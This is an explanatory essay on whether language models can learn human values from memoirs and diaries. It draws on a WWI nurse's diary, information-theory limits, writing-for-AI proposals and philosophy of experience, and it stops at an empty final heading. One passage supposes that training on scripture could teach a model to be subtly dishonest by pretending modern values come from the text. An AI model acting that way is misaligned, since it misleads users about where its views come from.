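# Can AI learn human values from written accounts of lived experience?

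## What it would mean to learn values from text

Language models are AI systems trained to predict text. Some of that text comes from diaries, memoirs, interviews and essays in which people describe their own lives and reveal much of what they care about. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people would want them to, would like to know how much of this a model can pick up. The answer depends on what "learning a value" means, and one nurse's diary is enough to show how several meanings differ.

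In May 1915 Katherine Evelyn Luard was on night duty at a dressing station for wounded officers, close behind the front in northern France. On the 12th she wrote in *Diary of a Nursing Sister on the Western Front, 1914-1915* that her room was crammed with lilac, which she meant to take to the graves the next day in jam tins. Three men died that night. On the 13th she wrote "Can't face the graves to-day". On the 15th she took white lilac to twelve of the graves, and noted that the crosses carried the men's names and regiments. By the 21st she had lost count of the dead and thought there were about twenty-four.

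Now imagine a reader who has never lived and has no body, no childhood and nobody to lose. We can ask three things about what this reader takes from the diary.

- Does the reader learn what those nights were like for Luard?
- Does the reader learn what Luard values?
- Does the reader come to act on that value?

The phenomenal character of an experience is what it is like for the one who has it, and knowing this is called what-it-is-like knowledge. Anyone who has had toothache has this knowledge of toothache. Luard's diary is a first-person account, a person's own description of what she lived through and how it felt, but she writes little about how it felt beyond calling the night awful. A human reader fills in the rest from bad nights of their own. A nurse on a children's cancer ward drew on her own life in a similar way in *Paediatric oncology ward nurses' experiences of patients' deaths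 in China*, an interview study. She said that hearing a doctor declare a child dead tore her heart, and added that she has a son and knows how it feels to be a parent. Philosophers have long disputed whether a reader without such experience could gain this knowledge by reading, using the example of a scientist who knows colour only from books.

A value is something a person cares about for its own sake and would stand by on reflection, unlike a passing want such as Luard's wish for sleep. The lilac looks like a sign of something more lasting, because it seems to have mattered to her that somebody should visit these men. She also wrote that it was better to see them like that than in their last days, so the visit may have been partly for her own sake. A stated value is something a person says or writes that they care about. Luard would have stated one if she had written that nobody should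 be buried and forgotten, but these entries contain no such sentence.

Economists often use revealed preference instead, inferring what people want from what they choose. Luard had the flowers on the 13th but did not go, so her choices alone would wrongly suggest that she preferred to stay away from the dead, a mistake that five words in her diary correct.

The same error can happen on a large scale. In an example from *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), a user's wish for meaningful connection becomes "engagement metrics" in a recommender system, then daily active users for the company and quarterly revenue for the market. Alignment research often makes a similar substitution. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment and found that 79% neither define nor describe values, while 82% treat preferences as a stand-in for them.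 The sample accounts for some of this, since the search started from four papers and at least three of those are about training on human feedback. Still, the annotators agreed on the preference question 85.5% of the time. They also looked for thick description, a term from anthropology for a description that includes the context and meaning of an act. ("She left flowers" is thin, and adding that she left them two days late, in jam tins, for men who had died at her station makes it thicker.) They classed only 3% of the papers as thick, but they agreed on that question just 52.8% of the time, so the figure deserves little weight.

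Adopting a value means being disposed to act on it, which is different from being able to describe it. Saying that an AI system has adopted a value leaves open whether it feels anything. A swindler who sells fake relics to bereaved families could study Luard's diary and learn very well what mourners value, and that knowledge would make him a better swindler. Researchers can test a model's understanding of a value separately from its disposition to act on it. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) takes ten standard values from psychology, such as benevolence and security, records which of them a model endorses in a given scenario, and compares those with the values expressed in the dialogue the model then writes.

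### How a language model learns from text

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. Developers split a large amount of general text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and have the model assign a probability to every token that could come next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so it is one bit for a probability of one half and three bits for one eighth. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and repeats this over a huge number of tokens. The model can learn regularities in what people care about without anyone labeling them as values, because they help it predict text. For example, knowing something about nurses, graves and exhaustion helps it guess how a line beginning "Can't face the" continues in a wartime nurse's diary. But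 the same training also rewards good predictions of a war profiteer's letters, so pretraining by itself doesn't train the model to favor the nurse's values over the profiteer's.

Fine-tuning is later training on a smaller, selected dataset to shape how the model behaves. In one version, developers collect examples of good answers and continue the prediction training on them. In another, the model produces two answers to the same prompt, a person or another model picks the better one, and training makes answers like it more likely. This often involves a separate model that has learned from many such picks to score answers. Smart and colleagues trace this comparison method back to revealed preference theory, because it uses the picks as a proxy for the values of whoever made them. Human values may therefore influence a model both through the text it learns to predict and through the judgments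 used to train its answers.

Current leading models take in images as well as text, and developers also train them on tasks where the training signal comes from the result of an action, such as writing code that has to run. A learner that has only text is therefore an idealisation, but a useful one, because it isolates what can be learned from writing.

### Text as a channel

One argument puts a ceiling on what any reader could learn. Take a writer with some value, V. The value shapes what the writer notices about themselves, S, and what they notice shapes the text, T. If T depends on V only through S, then

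I(V;T) ≤ I(V;S)

The letter I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is usually measured in bits, and one bit halves a set of equally likely possibilities. The formula means that the text can hold no more information about the value than the writer's self-knowledge does. Information theorists call this the data processing inequality, and it applies to any chain in which each link depends only on the link before it.

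Suppose a nurse cares most about one of four things: that patients feel no pain, that no patient dies alone, that the ward runs in good order, or that the doctors think well of her. A reader who considers the four equally likely needs two bits of information to identify the right one. The nurse knows only whether she is there for the patients or for the job, which is one bit. If she is there for the patients, and everything she writes comes from this self-knowledge, then however much she writes, the reader still can't tell whether she cares most about preventing pain or about making sure no patient dies alone. If she writes vaguely or hides things, the reader gets less than one bit.

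The closest published version of the argument concerns feedback and not diaries. Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, a preprint by an independent researcher, models a chain from a person's values to their inner judgement to the feedback they give, and derives from it a minimum rate of error. In the simplest case a learner has to pick out which of M equally likely targets a person has in mind. If the feedback carries at most C bits, the learner is wrong at least this often:

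1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M

With sixteen targets and a one-bit signal such as a thumbs up or down, that comes to 1 − 2/4, or half the time. Cao concludes that adding labels alone cannot overcome this limit, because each signal carries too little information. A fuller response from the person can carry more, but no more than their inner judgement contains.

### What writers give away

A great deal hangs on the word "only". Suppose the imaginary nurse's diary records, night after night and without comment, that she stayed on past the end of her shift with whoever was dying. She has never drawn a conclusion from this. The reader can, and now has both bits. The inequality is still true, but its condition has failed, because a second path runs from her value to what she did and from there to the page. If A stands for the traces that arrive by that path, the correct ceiling is

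I(V;T) ≤ I(V;S,A)

and in the example this is the full two bits.

Real accounts are full of such traces. Some lie in what the writer records doing, like the lilac, and others in what the writer dwells on. The nurse in China who spoke of her son also described a girl whose mother had prepared a dumpling for her to eat after a lumbar puncture; the girl died and nobody ate it. The nurse told this story to explain why she felt lost, and the researchers categorized it under loss and helplessness, but it also shows what she had been paying attention to. Other traces lie in what a writer leaves out or barely mentions. After a day and a night among the wounded, Luard mentions only in brackets, while praising the cook, that she had eaten nothing since breakfast. Omissions are the hardest traces to interpret, because silence about one's own hunger can come from devotion, modesty, or the manners of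 1915.

Psychologists have measured something like this second path. In the picture-story method, people write stories about pictures, and coders score the stories for the motives of achievement, closeness to others and power. The same people also describe their own motives, usually on a questionnaire. Köllner and Schultheiss (2014), in *Meta-analytic evidence of low convergence between implicit and explicit measures*, pooled 56 samples with 6,151 people and found a correlation of 0.13 between the two kinds of score, so the scores share less than 2% of their variance. For power, the correlation was 0.04, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

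The stories carry information about their writers that the writers' own reports largely miss. Two findings suggest that the low correlation is not simply due to noise in the story scores. The scores predict outcomes, and these differ from the outcomes that self-reports predict. Schultheiss (2013), in *Are implicit motives revealed in mere words?*, also found that counts of certain kinds of words in the stories agree with the coders' scores and change when an experimenter arouses the motive.

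It is less clear whether that information concerns values. Köllner and Schultheiss treat these motives as non-conscious capacities for pleasure in certain things, and they group a person's values with the conscious self-image instead. Someone whose stories reveal a taste for power might well disown it on reflection, in which case it is not a value in the sense defined above. The studies are good evidence that the second path exists, but weaker evidence that it conveys what people would stand by.

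Traces are also hard to interpret one text at a time. In *Values in Words*, Boyd, Wilson and colleagues (2015) had 767 people write for at least six minutes about the values that guide their lives, then counted words by theme. They saw no particularly strong values in one participant's questionnaire, but work-related words made up 4.8% of the same person's essay, against an average of 1.1% across the sample. In such a short essay, that is about four words, far too few to settle anything about the participant. Still, the example shows that a reader can learn nothing from such a count without knowing how often other people use those words. A model trained on millions of accounts has that background, so it may learn more from a diary than the diarist meant to say.

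Such a reader might even infer values that left no trace. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) notes that people care about much more than their actions can show. He argues that values have a rational structure, which would let an AI system infer some of them from others as well as from behaviour. There is some evidence that models can infer a person's character from a narrative. *Stories of Your Life as Others* (2026) had models write life stories to fit detailed personality profiles. It reports that a signal of personality can be recovered from the stories, and that leaked biographical facts do not explain it. But the writers were also models, and a model may leave clues that are unusually easy for other models to detect.

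All of this concerns knowledge of values, which is different from sharing them or knowing what an experience was like. The swindler can have both bits about the nurse and still rob her, and he can have them without knowing what her nights were like.

The research and arguments do not address the three questions equally. The proposal that people write about their lives for AI systems to read involves both knowing values and acting on them, since it would achieve little if models learned what people care about and then ignored it. The thought experiment about colour and pain concerns only what an experience is like, as do the experiments on people and models that learn about sensation from language. Studies of how well a report predicts another person's experience also address only this question, although predicting a feeling may fall short of knowing it. Knowledge of values is the subject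 of work that predicts a person's values from interviews and conversations, compares what people write with what they value, or collects values by asking about past choices. Studies that train models on stories and explanations and then examine their behaviour test whether a model comes to act on a value.

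## The proposal to write about one's life for AI to read

Several writers have urged people to write for AI systems as well as for humans. In *If You Are Reading This, AI, Please Be Kind*, a Bloomberg Opinion column, the economist Tyler Cowen (2025) points out that anyone who posts online is already writing for AI and thinks people should do it on purpose. One of his reasons is that influencing a model even slightly could spread an idea to many people, since he uses language models at least ten times as much as Google and expects others to follow. Another is what he calls intellectual immortality. A model that has taken in most of a person's writing will have a picture of how that person thinks, and the person's great-grandchildren could consult it.

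Cowen's advice to write about feelings is part of his hope that writers can achieve immortality through good AI likenesses. He tells them to let AIs know "what upsets you, what you really treasure", because future AI versions of them will then be livelier and attract more interest. A good likeness of Luard would have to include her concern for the graves, but the AI producing it wouldn't need to act on that concern.

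*You Should Write More Online*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen, argues that people who stay silent are erasing their facts, values and preferences from future models. Models learn from people's writing in pretraining, and developers also train models on text that other models wrote. Gwern suggests that a diary in an early training set might therefore affect later models that never process the diary itself, but he doesn't estimate the size of this effect. In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, a 2024 podcast conversation, he compared writing to voting, with tokens as the currency. Patel asked whether he meant steering AI or making sure that his own values and persona persist inside it, and he said he meant both.

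In *Writing for LLMs So They Listen*, Gwern recommends writing autobiography, odd incidents, and preferences that would surprise people who know the writer's social group. The penalty used in pretraining suggests why surprise matters. Suppose nine people in ten like the sea, and a model assigns that probability. When a diarist says she likes the sea, the penalty is only about 0.15 bits, so training on the sentence barely changes the model. If one person in a thousand dreads the sea, and the model assigns that probability, the penalty is about ten bits when a diarist says so, and training has much more to correct. Gwern's ideal text is a farmer's account of building a fence, written in an African language that hardly exists online, with the materials he rejected, the things that broke, and the village gossips who ended up helping him. Gwern thinks fiction has less effect, because models learn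 to treat what is true in a novel as true only within that novel. He calls all of this speculation.

Another of Gwern's claims weakens the case for writing about one's values in particular. In the interview he predicts that historians of the far future will be able to use whatever a person wrote to recover any stable trait, meaning anything that would survive amnesia from a blow to the head. They won't recover what the person could have forgotten, such as a feeling on a certain day or an opinion of a film. Values are among the more stable things about people, so if he is right, Luard's concern for the dead might come through in letters about almost anything. We would then need the diary mainly for details such as the lilac and the jam tins.

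Gwern's evidence that writing influences models comes from two cases, his own and that of the journalist Kevin Roose. He reports that models have a "Gwern" mentor persona, which tends to appear when a conversation turns to language models. A researcher called Janus traces it to Gwern's early writing about GPT-3. Roose had a notorious conversation with Microsoft's chatbot Sydney in 2023, and Gwern says that later models treat Roose badly because of it. Many other people have written about both men, so we can learn little from their cases about an unknown diarist. Both cases also concern how models portray or treat a person, which is different from taking on that person's values.

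An older proposal on the forum LessWrong, chris fong's Kindness Project, does aim at a particular value. It would be a website where people tell stories about how kindness affected them or someone else. The site would translate its prompt into every language, filter out duplicates, run contests to attract contributors, and link the stories from Reddit, where developers' scrapers would find them. Sister projects would cover values such as wisdom and integrity. Given enough stories, fong expects a model to form a detailed concept of kindness. But the swindler who sells fake relics also has a detailed concept of kindness, so a model would need something more to be kind. One reader replied that a clever model might not need stories with labelled morals. The reader was more interested in accounts of moral change or of times when people felt misunderstood.

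### What later training does to the text

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, answered the advocates in November 2025 in Astral Codex Ten's *Writing For The AIs*. He was responding to an essay about them by Dan Kagan-Kans, The American Scholar's *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening*. (A shoggoth is a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's stories, and people in AI use the word as a nickname for language models.)

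Alexander doubts that writing a good argument for atheism would make future AIs more likely to be atheists. He argues that companies won't leave a subject as sensitive as religion to the training text. They will train models to be neutral, and whatever else they train into the models will shift their religious opinions too. AI Futures Project makes a fuller case for the same view in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*. It notes that Claude, Anthropic's model, seems to share the company's interest in altruism and animal rights, although most people who write online care less about these things. It also expects later training to matter more as companies devote a larger share of their computing to it, but knows of no formal argument linking share of computing to share of values.

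The Claude example is decent evidence that developers can override the balance of opinion in the training text, but weaker evidence that the text doesn't matter. Fine-tuning may have given Claude its interest in animals, but much of what Claude can say about why people care for animals presumably came from people who wrote about them. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten similarly argued that pretraining teaches a model to predict text, wise or not, and graders then reward the better answers, so good writing gives the later stage something to draw on.

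This defence leaves developers in charge of what the model does with the writing. Sean Goedecke accepts this in *Writing for AIs is a good way to reach more humans*. He writes for AI so that models will pass his ideas about software work on to other engineers, and he agrees with Alexander that trying to shape a model's personality is pointless. He expects that companies would take over the job if it did work. Another commenter quoted a passage from Alexander's fiction in which an AI says that a starving mother who gave her child her last bowl of soup made it slightly more charitable, provided the child later wrote a kind word about her in a memoir. Someone replied that it was a good line, but that one day's decisions by OpenAI's alignment team could plausibly matter more.

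### How much text one life adds

Suppose companies did leave a model's opinions to the text. Alexander says his essay would still be a drop in the ocean of everything people have written about religion. We can put an illustrative number on the drop. Take someone who writes 5 million words in a lifetime, about 270 a day for fifty years, and puts all of them online. Assume that three words make four tokens and that the training corpus has 15 trillion tokens. Then

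5 million × 4/3 ≈ 6.7 million tokens

6.7 million / 15 trillion ≈ 0.00000044

or about 4 tokens in every 10 million. By comparison, one controlled study of training on chosen documents used a share of roughly 1%. To reach 1% of our imaginary corpus we would need 150 billion tokens, the life's work of about 22,500 such writers. (The researchers' 1% needn't be the smallest share that would have an effect.)

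Some people have tried to increase the amount of such text by generating it with machines. Aaron Silverbook's *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice* reports a set of 5,000 novels about a friendly, helpful AI, and mentions the cost of generating about a billion tokens of training text. On our assumptions, a billion tokens is equivalent to 150 lifetimes of writing, but less than 0.01% of the training corpus. Gwern's doubts about fiction would also apply to these novels.

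The calculation counts every text once and weights all tokens equally, unlike real training. Gwern notes that developers often train on sources such as Wikipedia many more times than on others, so a model sees a writer's work more often if it ends up there. A writer's ideas also enter the training data when other people discuss them. Goedecke gives the example of "glue work", Tanya Reilly's term for the under-rewarded coordination that holds a team together. Far more people know the term than know her talk, and he found that GPT-5 used it immediately when asked about coordination work. Copying text can backfire because developers remove duplicates, and Gwern warns that they may also remove an essay full of long quotations.

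The calculation also omits retrieval. A model that searches the web can find a diary when a user asks about its subject, even if the diary was a negligible part of the model's training data or absent from it. Alexander mentions that GPT sometimes refers him to his own posts, and a commenter asked how that could happen if his writing is such a tiny part of the training data. Search may explain some of it, and other people quoting him may explain more.

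Developers can raise or lower a diary's share of the training data by any amount. If they pick it for a small fine-tuning set, it may be a large part of what the model trains on at that stage, whereas a diary behind a login page will probably contribute nothing. Apart from these choices, most of these corrections favour people who already have many readers.

Alexander's "drop in the ocean" argument assumes that an AI takes a weighted average of the opinions in its corpus, but a model that predicts text well has to keep the views of atheists and believers apart. If we want a model to know about a value, it is more useful to compare one person's writing with other texts on the same subject, since it can be a large share of them. Gwern guesses that his essay on writing for AI is a nontrivial percentage of everything online about that exact topic. A nurse's description of nights on an unusual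 kind of ward might also be a large share of what has been written about it. If we want to change how a model acts in general, the share of the whole corpus is probably closer to the right measure, and an account of one life is a tiny part of that.

Gwern says that people outside the AI labs and a handful of key roles have almost no influence, and that text is one of the few ways to have any. He doesn't claim that it gives them much. Kagan-Kans compares writing for AI to voting in an election, which people do because they think it right to state their wishes, without expecting to swing the result. For him, the practical question is whether a writer's influence grows from model to model, because each amplifies ideas from the last, or gets diluted as AI systems rely more on their own reasoning. Adam Scholl, an alignment researcher, told him that what remained after dilution would be a "rather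 uninspiring amount of influence".

### What an AI could work out for itself

A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person, could take the question of atheism well beyond anything in Alexander's essay, so it might not need to read it. Some commenters on Astral Codex Ten replied that AI systems have to pass through less capable stages first, and could learn from people then. Another suggested that an AI might be very good at recognising good arguments but less good at inventing them.

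This objection applies less to memoirs than to arguments, and Gwern chose his advice with it in mind. He tries to write down preferences and judgements because, as he told Patel, "the AI cannot eat ice cream for you". An AI can't work out by reasoning alone which flavour somebody likes, or that a nurse in 1915 wanted to take lilac to twelve graves. But if de Font-Reaulx is right that values have a rational structure, it could infer some of a person's values from others, though it would need a few to start from.

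Alexander wonders why anyone would need a whole writing career to tell an AI their values when a short list of moral opinions might be enough. One answer is that a list leaves out what writers reveal without noticing, such as the subjects they return to over years of posts or diary entries.

He is more troubled by whether he should want his values to have this influence. He has a half-formed hope that an AI able to model him would shift towards his values. But he divides values into a shared substructure, such as fairness and freedom, and a superstructure that people build for themselves. An AI that consults models of people about their values must already have much of the substructure, and the superstructure is by definition not meant to be imposed on others. He asks whether he should vote against abolishing love if everyone in the year 3000 wants to abolish it, and whether he could stop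 his descendants from writing bad poetry.

This worry is mostly about AI systems adopting a writer's values. An AI could know what Alexander treasured and weigh it alongside what everybody else treasured, without forcing it on anyone. A commenter compared moral essays to photographs of a city, which a later generation could use to reconstruct the whole without adopting any one photographer's view. Gwern argues more bluntly that people who don't write are giving up their say in the future. That doesn't settle whether they should have a say, but their silence wouldn't make the training text neutral, since it would still contain other people's values.

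Somebody also has to decide which writing a model should act on. Alexander describes meeting a man with good connections at major AI companies who planned to train models on hundreds of great works, from the Torah to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*, so that they would internalise humanity's collective wisdom. Alexander argued against the plan, and in the comments on his post he explained why, using the Bible as an example. A model might take the Bible literally, including the parts about killing idolaters. It might learn to read modern liberal values into the text and pretend they came from it, which would train it to be subtly dishonest. Or it might average the Bible with the Mahabharata, with unpredictable results, because reconciling the two takes the very wisdom that the training was supposed to produce. A large collection of memoirs would pose the same problem. It would include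 nurses and war profiteers, and the developers would have to choose whose values the model should act on.

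## What books cannot teach about colour and pain

Before anyone chooses which memoirs a model should act on, it helps to know how much a reader can learn about a life from a memoir. Most readers of Luard's diary can draw on bad nights of their own to understand hers. Philosophers have argued for more than forty years about what someone with no such experience could learn, usually using the example of a scientist called Mary.

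Jackson (1982), in *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, imagines a scientist, Mary, who has to study the world from a black-and-white room through a black-and-white television. She specialises in the neurophysiology of vision and learns every physical fact about what happens when people look at ripe tomatoes or the sky, from which wavelengths stimulate the eye to how the nervous system makes the vocal cords contract when somebody says the sky is blue. Jackson thinks it obvious that she learns something when she leaves the room and sees colour for herself. Since she already had all the physical information, he concludes that physicalism, the view that the physical facts are all the facts, is false. Philosophers call this the knowledge argument. Jackson says it works just as well for taste, hearing and bodily sensations, including what he calls "the hurtfulness of pains".

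The same paper has another character, Fred, who sees two colours where everyone else sees one. To him they differ as much as yellow and blue do. He sorts ripe tomatoes into two groups by colour, and sorts them the same way after someone has shuffled them out of his sight. He has often tried to teach his friends the difference, without success. Mary's books were all science, whereas Fred's friends have his own first-person account, but they still don't know what his extra colour is like.

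Jackson wanted to refute physicalism, but the question of what readers can learn depends only on the weaker claim that Mary lacks something until she sees colour. Many physicalists accept this claim and explain it without giving up physicalism. Jackson later changed his mind, and his *Postscript on Qualia* argues that someone with enough physical information about our world could in principle deduce the redness of red, however it may seem to us. This wouldn't help a reader of memoirs much, because memoirs contain almost none of that information.

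In his 1982 paper, Jackson also defended the possibility that qualia, his word for the felt qualities of experience, have no effect on the physical world. He suggested that an event in the brain could cause both the feeling of pain and the words "It hurts", without the feeling causing the words, just as a projector produces both the image of Lee Marvin's fist and the image of John Wayne's head jerking back. On this view, Luard's feelings had no effect on what she wrote. Even if Jackson was right about this, a reader could still learn from a diary how someone felt, including when they were in pain and how badly, because two effects of one cause tend to occur together.

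### Pain for the first time

Seeing red for the first time doesn't obviously teach Mary anything about what matters, but feeling pain for the first time might. Kahane (2009) argues in *Feeling pain for the very first time* that this experience gives a person normative knowledge, meaning knowledge of what is good or bad, or of what there is reason to do.

Mørch's *Phenomenal Knowledge Why* gives a version of the story in which Mary knows all the physiology of pain but can't feel bodily pain herself, because she has congenital insensitivity to it. She finds a cure, uses it on herself, and then burns her hand in an accident. Mørch reports Kahane's view that Mary then learns what pain is like, why it is bad, and why we should not inflict it on others.

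Kahane argues against internalism, a family of theories on which a person's reasons for acting depend on that person's own motives. Before the accident, Mary might have known everything about her motives, including that she would want a burn to stop. In that case, if reasons came only from motives, she would have had nothing left to learn about her reasons. Yet she seems to learn something about the burn itself. An internalist could answer that Mary has acquired a new motive and mistaken it for a discovery about the burn.

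Philosophers also disagree about whether there are moral facts to discover. David Chalmers wrote that moral facts, unlike feelings, aren't forced on us, so we can deny that they exist. Kahane replied, in a footnote that Mørch quotes, that the badness of pain is forced on us through a feeling. If he is right, the feeling is evidence about a value, and that evidence isn't in any book.

Mørch's own argument doesn't require moral facts. She thinks Mary also learns why people in fact try to avoid pain. Another of her characters, Maya, has never felt pain and doesn't know that people avoid it. Maya steps barefoot on a nail, and from this single case she can predict that she and everyone else will try to avoid the feeling unless they have a reason to put up with it.

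A language model is in the opposite position. It can predict very confidently that people avoid pain, because it has trained on a vast number of texts in which they do, but its prediction rests on that pattern. If the texts had described people who seek out headaches and flee from sunshine, it would have learned that pattern just as readily. Maya has a reason to find such people baffling. (Patients with a rare condition called pain asymbolia report pains that they have no inclination to avoid, and Mørch limits her claim to pain that feels normal.)

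These stories suggest an argument about text-trained systems:

1. Some values rest on what experiences are like.
2. To know what an experience is like, one must have had it or a similar one.
3. A system trained only on text has had no such experiences.
4. So it cannot fully know those values.

The conclusion also requires the assumption that fully knowing a value includes knowing what it is based on. People can know that a banknote is worth ten pounds without knowing anything about central banks. How much the conclusion matters therefore depends on what a learner misses when it knows a value only partly.

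### Which values depend on how things feel

The men in the twelve graves felt nothing when Luard brought them lilac. If she cared that somebody should visit them, that value didn't depend on anything they experienced, and a reader might learn it from a written account. The same seems true of keeping a promise to someone who has died. The claim that values depend on experience is far more plausible for the relief of pain, comfort, and much of what parents hope for their children.

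Philosophers disagree even about whether pain is bad because of how it feels. Many hold that people could have the sensation of pain without disliking it, and that such pain wouldn't be bad in itself. Some infer that pain is bad only because people dislike it. If so, the argument loses its best example, because people constantly write about what they dislike and a model can learn this from text. Kahane argues in *Pain, Dislike, and Experience* that the inference fails. One can accept that pain isn't bad when nobody dislikes it and still think that, when pain is bad, the way it feels makes it bad.

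L. A. Paul, a philosopher at Yale, extends the claim from sensations to whole ways of living. Paul (2019), in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, imagines that Dracula offers to make you a vampire. Your vampire friends all recommend it, and one says you have to become a vampire to understand its value. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it is a new kind of experience and you can't know what it is like until you have it. She calls it personally transformative if it changes something central in what you care about. Her real-life examples include having a child, joining the military and emigrating. *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (Paul, 2015) argues that you can't rationally choose to have a child, or to remain childless, based on what you think having one would be like for you.

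The difficulty concerns one term in a standard calculation. Decision theorists compute the expected value of a choice by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Paul's claim is that a prospective parent can't fill in the values. One reply is to treat a value like any other unknown quantity. Suppose someone thinks there is a 70% chance that she would find parenthood worth 10 on some scale, and a 30% chance that she would find it worth −5. Then

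0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−5) = 5.5

and she can compare this with the figure for staying childless. *Expecting the Unexpected*, published in the same journal volume as Paul's 2015 paper, defends estimates of this sort. *Expecting the Unexpected* argues that new experiences often resemble familiar ones, which gives people partial knowledge of what the new ones are like, and that this is often enough to assign probabilities to how desirable they would find them.

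Other people's reports can also supply some of those probabilities. Paul grants that a prospective parent should consult friends, relatives and experts, but says they can tell her only what it was like for them. This limits what a person can learn about her own future. An AI system learning what parenthood means to people needs exactly these reports, because it is not trying to predict its own experience. If it then advises a particular person, its advice also depends on how well they predict someone else's experience, which researchers can test.

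In Paul's vampire example, everyone who can report on being a vampire has already become one, and Paul suspects that the bite may have twisted their desires. Memoirs of parenthood likewise come from people whom parenthood has changed, and parents who regret it may be less willing to publish. A model that learned the value of having children only from parents would learn only how they see it after that change. It would need to read childless people as well, though neither group can speak for both sides when someone is deciding whether to have children.

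The philosopher Fiona Woollard's pregnancy is a real case of something close to Mary's release. Woollard had long been interested in the ethics of abortion. The John Templeton Foundation's *Pregnant Pause* reports that once she was pregnant, she found most of the philosophical literature dissatisfying because it gave no accurate sense of what being pregnant involves. She also had trouble explaining her new understanding to people who had never been pregnant. This is one person's account of herself, and pregnancy may have changed what she cared about as well as what she knew. Still, it suggests that a large, careful literature can leave out something its readers would have thought relevant. It is harder to say whether that something was impossible to write down or had simply not been written down.

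### Abilities instead of facts

David Lewis, a physicalist, accepted that Mary needs experience but denied that it teaches her any new fact. Lewis (1983), in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, argues that knowing what Vegemite, a yeast spread, tastes like is a set of abilities rather than information. These are the abilities to recognise the taste, to imagine it, and to predict your own behaviour by imagining. Someone who knows the taste can easily predict whether she would eat a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. Lewis (1988), *What Experience Teaches*, also includes the ability to remember the experience.

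Lewis illustrates the view with a machine that looks rather like today's AI systems. It has a data bank that can store what people tell it, reason with that information and answer questions. It also has a pattern recogniser, which makes a template of any pattern it is shown and uses the template to recognise the pattern later. Such a machine may be unable to make a template from a stored description. If it has a full description of a pattern but has never been shown it, Lewis says it lacks an ability, not information, though he adds that it lacks information in usable form. He thinks people might be similar.

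On this view, a model that had read everything about toothache could know every fact about it, including every fact about how bad it is, but would lack the template that comes from having had it. Learning values then depends on having this knowledge in a form that can be used to make judgements. Someone who has had toothache can imagine having it on the morning of her daughter's wedding and judge what she would give to be rid of it. A model has to reach the same judgement from descriptions. Researchers can check how well it does this, but they have no comparable check for whether it knows what toothache is like.

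Lewis thought it obvious that lessons can't give people these abilities. That seems right for imagining a taste but is less clear for the others, since people blind from birth can learn a good deal from conversation about how colours relate to one another. A reader might also learn to predict behaviour without the imaginative experiment Lewis had in mind.

One objection to Lewis is that knowing how to do something may be a kind of factual knowledge. Mary would then learn a fact after all when she gains her new abilities. *Lewis on Materialism and Experience* (2015) suggests that Lewis could have answered this objection. The idea behind the objection also leads to a more detailed account of what readers can learn.

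### What testimony can convey

People often write to tell others what an experience is like. Karl Marlantes, who fought in a war, wrote *What It Is Like to Go to War* for politicians and for young people who might enlist. If nobody can learn this from a book, his effort seems wasted. Cath (2018), in *Knowing What It Is Like and Testimony*, tries to explain how Marlantes's readers and the pessimists, who doubt that testimony can teach what an experience is like, can both be right.

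Cath starts by comparing knowing what an experience is like to knowing where something is. John knows where the best coffee is if he knows of some place that the best coffee is there. In the same way, Mary knows what it is like to go to war if she knows of some way of feeling that going to war feels that way. But knowing a correct answer isn't always enough. Suppose Miguel shows Mary a photo of the inside of a café in Norwich and says it has the best flat white in the city. She now knows something true about where the coffee is, but she couldn't find it. Cath suggests that someone who has only read about war similarly knows true answers but not in the right way, because their idea of the feeling doesn't come from feelings of their own.

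He then borrows an example from the philosopher Kendall Walton. Oscar is exploring a cave, and Emily, imagining herself in his place, begins to panic. She can use her own panic as a sample and think that Oscar feels like *this*. Emily hasn't been in the cave, but her knowledge of Oscar is more intimate than anything she could get from a description alone. This gives Cath an intermediate case, and he distinguishes three standards of knowledge, each of which involves knowing that w is a way the experience feels:

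- **Gold:** the person's idea of w comes from attending to her own experience of the very thing in question.
- **Silver:** her idea of w comes from attending to other experiences of her own that feel similar in relevant respects.
- **Bronze:** she knows that w is a way it feels, but not through any such experience.

The pessimists are right that a book can't give its readers gold, but it can give them silver by telling them which of their own experiences to draw on. Cath imagines an ambulance officer who has spent years with injured, traumatised and sometimes violent people. When the officer reads Marlantes, she learns which parts of her work resemble combat, and her memories of them become part of her idea of war. The nurse in China who understood a bereaved mother by thinking of her own son did something similar.

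The distinction also gives Cath an answer to Paul, who argues that you can't estimate the value of parenthood without knowing what it is like, and can't know what it is like without having had a child. Cath thinks no single reading of "knowing" makes both premises plausible. If it means gold knowledge, only parents have it, but it is no longer obvious that an estimate requires it. If silver is enough, people who have looked after younger siblings or babysat already have some. In a passage Cath quotes, Paul denies that a prospective parent can determine the values "with any degree of accuracy at all". That seems too strong for someone who has spent ten years helping to raise her brothers, although it may be about right for somebody who has never held a baby.

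Cath's route to silver would not work for a reader with no experience of any kind. Silver draws on the reader's own past, so this reader is left with bronze. Telling them that shellfire is like a violent shift on an ambulance only adds another description. Paul makes the same point about metaphor when she says that comparisons work only on people who have had the right sort of experiences, and she invites us to describe the colour of the sky without using colour words.

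Bronze knowledge can still be extensive. Cath notes that one person can know better than another what war is like by knowing more truths about it, for example by having studied soldiers' comradeship and elation as well as their guilt and shame. A model could know more of these truths than any veteran, from many wars and both sides of each. But Cath separates the number of truths a person knows from the quality of her access to them, so adding more bronze knowledge does not produce silver knowledge. If two people know all the same answers and only one of them has been to war, that person still knows better what it is like.

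### Whether a model has felt anything

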